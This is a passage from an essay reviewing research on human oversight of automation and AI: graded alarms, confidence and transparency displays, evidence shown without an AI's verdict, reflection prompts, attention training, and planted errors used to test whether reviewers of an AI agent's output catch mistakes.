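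Accountability has limits. The students expected to explain themselves soon after the session, but an engineer may approve a change whose flaw appears a year later. A severe penalty also has little effect on someone who thinks an error is practically impossible, as the lawyers who cited invented cases may have thought.

### Showing which outputs to doubt

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, though its sensors often provide more information than it shows. A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm system, also indicates how likely the event is.

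Suppose 100 alarms sound and half are real. An operator who answers them all without checking is wrong 50 times. Now suppose the system divides the same alarms into 50 red ones, of which 45 are real, and 50 amber ones, of which 5 are real. An operator who answers every red alarm and ignores every amber one is wrong only 10 times. Checking a random alarm now corrects an error 10% of the time instead of 50%, so the operator can do well with far fewer checks.

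Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded and two-state alarms in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), while people also worked on another task. People with the graded alarm trusted it more, complied with it more and did better on both tasks. When people could check alerts against raw data, they handled the alerts better with either system, but those with the two-state alarm did worse on the other task as a result, while those with the graded alarm did not.

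The advantage does not seem to hold everywhere. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no benefit of graded alarms once checking became more costly. This is surprising, because information that replaces a check should be more useful when checks are costly. People may have given up most of their checks with both systems, leaving few that the graded alarm could make unnecessary.

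Confidence displays apply the same idea to advice. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested one with 30 flight instructors. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence at each moment.

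The pilots who saw the aid's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. These results show that pilots used the advice more wisely, but not that they looked at more of the evidence behind it.

An organisation can also use an AI's confidence to decide what people check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. A second AI searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate, repeating this 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority. When that share was 62% or lower, people judged the sentence instead.

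The majority verdict of several people replaced the AI's verdict on 280 sentences, or 15% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the majority was right on 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts. The researchers chose a cut-off that was among the best for these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

Each sentence had about 5.5 ratings, and people gave about 25 ratings an hour. At that speed, checking the 280 sentences would take about 60 hours, or two hours for each extra correct verdict. The method also does not catch the AI's confident mistakes. By the figures above, about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were on sentences that nobody checked.

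### Showing how the automation reached its advice

A more transparent display might help people see whether advice is wrong. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 193 people, mostly students, in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). In each of 120 missions, participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles, such as drones. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, while allowing for hazards such as thunderstorms. An automated aid recommended one of the vehicles. It used accurate information and recommended the right vehicle 65% of the time for some people and 90% of the time for others.

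All participants saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle. Half also saw which hazards it had counted and how much each had changed a score. The aid made mistakes by leaving out a hazard or miscalculating its effect, so the mistakes were visible in the fuller display.

With the basic display, people scored lower on good advice from the 65% aid than from the 90% aid. The fuller display removed this difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the fuller display stopped people from rejecting good advice just because the aid was often wrong. But to score a point, people also had to judge correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Someone who accepted the right vehicle but overlooked a harmless miscalculation got no point, so part of the improvement may have come from people judging the information's accuracy better.

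The fuller display did not stop people from accepting bad advice. With it, they rejected 76% of the weaker aid's wrong recommendations and 65% of the stronger aid's. They had rejected about the same share of the stronger aid's wrong recommendations, 67%, with the basic display. The stronger aid used inaccurate information in only 12 missions, and not all of those led to a wrong recommendation, so each person's rejection rate for that aid is based on few cases.

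People also made correct decisions faster with the fuller display, averaging 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0, and found the work slightly less demanding. They seem to have used the easier check to save time rather than to catch more errors. Gegoff and colleagues didn't record where people looked, so they couldn't tell whether people failed to look at the extra information or looked without understanding it.

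The stronger aid was probably still better. If the same share of each aid's errors led to a wrong recommendation, people using the 90% aid would accept less than half as many wrong recommendations, even though they rejected a smaller share of them.

The value of transparency also depends on what the display shows. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators on the Army's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. The automation took over tasks when it estimated that a pilot's workload was too high, and it performed most of them at about 80%. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for handing tasks over.

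Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel made workload worse, and they recommend hiding it by default. They report that it impaired monitoring, multitasking and the ability to anticipate events. Their own averages appear to show the opposite:

| Average over both ways of handing over tasks | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring score | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
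| Anticipating events (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Returns of gaze to the tracking task | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Only understanding was worse with the panel, as the researchers say. They reversed the signs of the first two scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and a misread sign could explain part of the contradiction. It can't explain the result for anticipating events, because they did not reverse that score. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study is poor evidence for or against showing the panel.

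With the panel on screen, pilots looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks less often, perhaps because they had one more thing to look at. The panel didn't significantly change how much they looked at tasks while the automation was doing them. That isn't surprising, because the panel explained when the automation would take over a task, not whether it was doing the task properly.

Pilots also spent less of their looking time on the automated fuel task when they had chosen to hand it over (13%) than when the system took it over without their approval (26%). Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. But automation that is about 80% reliable may need watching regardless of who switched it on.

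### Evidence without a verdict

Showing people the evidence without the AI's opinion of it may help them check AI output. In a second wave of their study, Jain and colleagues showed ten separate groups of about 72 people different parts of the AI's work on the doubtful sentences. The table shows how often people were right, depending on whether the AI's verdict was right.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
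|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The last group did best when the AI was right, but it also adopted some of the AI's errors, which cancelled out the benefit. The red box that Müller and colleagues added to pictures of chocolate moulds had a similar effect. People who saw only quotations still had to reach their own verdict. The quotations may also have been sound in some cases where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

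Search results without selected quotations made no detectable difference, which suggests that the benefit came from having the relevant passage found for them. In terms of the verification rule, the AI reduced *k* without telling people what to conclude.

Adding a confidence score to the verdict did not prevent overreliance, although one might have expected it to, given the icing experiment. But the researchers had already used confidence to select these sentences, so nearly all of the scores were low or middling and could do little to help people decide which verdicts to doubt.

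Showing evidence modestly raised overall accuracy on these sentences, from about 69% to 73%. In a later wave, when the pool of raters had more practice, it no longer improved accuracy. The fullest display, with verdicts and confidence, made people significantly less accurate than they were without help.

Practice could also account for about half of the improvement in the study's best result. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with those of people who saw evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. But the 89.3% figure used unaided ratings from the first wave. With unaided ratings from the later wave, the combined accuracy was 90.3%.

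### Prompts that force reflection

Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept an output, for example by making them decide before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs like this reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried gentler prompts in *An experimental comparison of cognitive forcing functions for execution plans in AI-assisted writing*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it, and planted an error in three of the plans. One prompt was to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and the other was to say which step mattered most and what would happen if it failed. Some people answered both prompts and some answered neither.

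The researchers conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance the most. People who received it accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who received the "what if" prompt. But neither group differed significantly from people who received no prompt, which is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to use a prompt.

The results on accuracy are harder still to interpret. In the raw figures, people with the assumptions prompt judged the AI's work most accurately. But after the researchers adjusted for the task and for differences between people, that group's odds of judging it correctly were less than half those of the group with no prompt. Also, 45 people finished with the assumptions prompt, compared with 60 with no prompt. If the prompt made more people drop out, those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

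The prompts seemed to change where people looked. In separate interviews with 12 people, Ghosh and colleagues saw participants return to plan steps and source documents they had skipped. Overall workload did not differ detectably between the four groups, so the assumptions prompt was not much of a burden. People rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, although it did not detectably reduce their errors. A company that chose prompts based on user ratings could therefore pick one that doesn't reduce errors.

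### Practice at dividing attention

Someone with several tasks needs to know how much worse they do at each one when their attention is elsewhere. Variable-priority training teaches this by having trainees practice concentrating mostly on one task for a while and then mostly on another.

Kramer, Larish and Strayer (1995) tested training with changing priorities on younger and older adults in *Training for Attentional Control in Dual Task Settings*. Participants watched six gauges and reset any that reached a critical level, while also solving sums in which letters replaced some of the numbers. People who practised with changing priorities learned faster and reached a higher level than those who always gave the two tasks equal priority. They also did better on two new tasks. Nobody in this experiment supervised automation, though, and knowing how to divide attention may not help someone who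 sees no reason to watch an automated gauge.

Doing the automated task by hand from time to time might help operators catch more of the automation's failures. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people track a target and manage fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges. People caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some of them then monitored the gauges themselves for 10 minutes, and after the automation took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures.

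Operators had to work for 10 minutes without the automation's help. This manual period may have worked by refreshing their skill at spotting faults, showing them how often faults occurred, or breaking the monotony. Only the first two explanations would give much reason to expect the benefit to last.

### Planted failures

AutoCAMS users checked more after they saw false diagnoses in training. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught more of the automation's failures when its reliability varied. Planted failures give operators this kind of exposure during ordinary work, and airport security services already use them. Software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags, then shows the screener a message that the weapon was not real.

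In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that people searching simulated baggage missed more weapons when weapons were rare. Short bursts of practice, in which weapons appeared often and people got full feedback, helped them miss fewer during long stretches with rare weapons and no feedback. The practice mainly made people more willing to report a weapon, so it also led to more false alarms.

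Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an AI agent's output to check whether the person overseeing it notices them. An overseer who missed one might then take a break, change duties or have more training. They report no test of the idea. The airport research they cite is about using planted images to measure screeners' performance, not to improve it.

Ghosh and colleagues planted errors in writing plans, and Anthropic planted dangerous commands, to measure how well people supervise AI. *Looks Fine to Me* comes closer to testing whether planted failures improve that supervision. Programmers in the study fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, though practice may also have helped.

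Reviewers find out about every planted failure they miss, which isn't true of real failures. Supervisors can also use planted failures to estimate how often a reviewer catches errors, though a precise estimate requires many of them. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 36% to 81%.

Planting too many failures can also make operators check more than the real danger justifies. In the earlier example of an agent's permission requests, one command in 10,000 was seriously harmful, and reading every request took about 28 hours for each harmful one. Planting one fake in every 200 requests would give the reviewer about 50 fakes for each real danger and a good reason to read carefully, but the reading would still take about 28 hours per harmful command. If a harmful command would only set work back by a day, the reviewer would spend more time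 reading than the command would have wasted.

The fakes also have to resemble real errors. If every fake is an obviously dangerous command, a reviewer could learn to catch them all and still approve a harmful command that looks routine.
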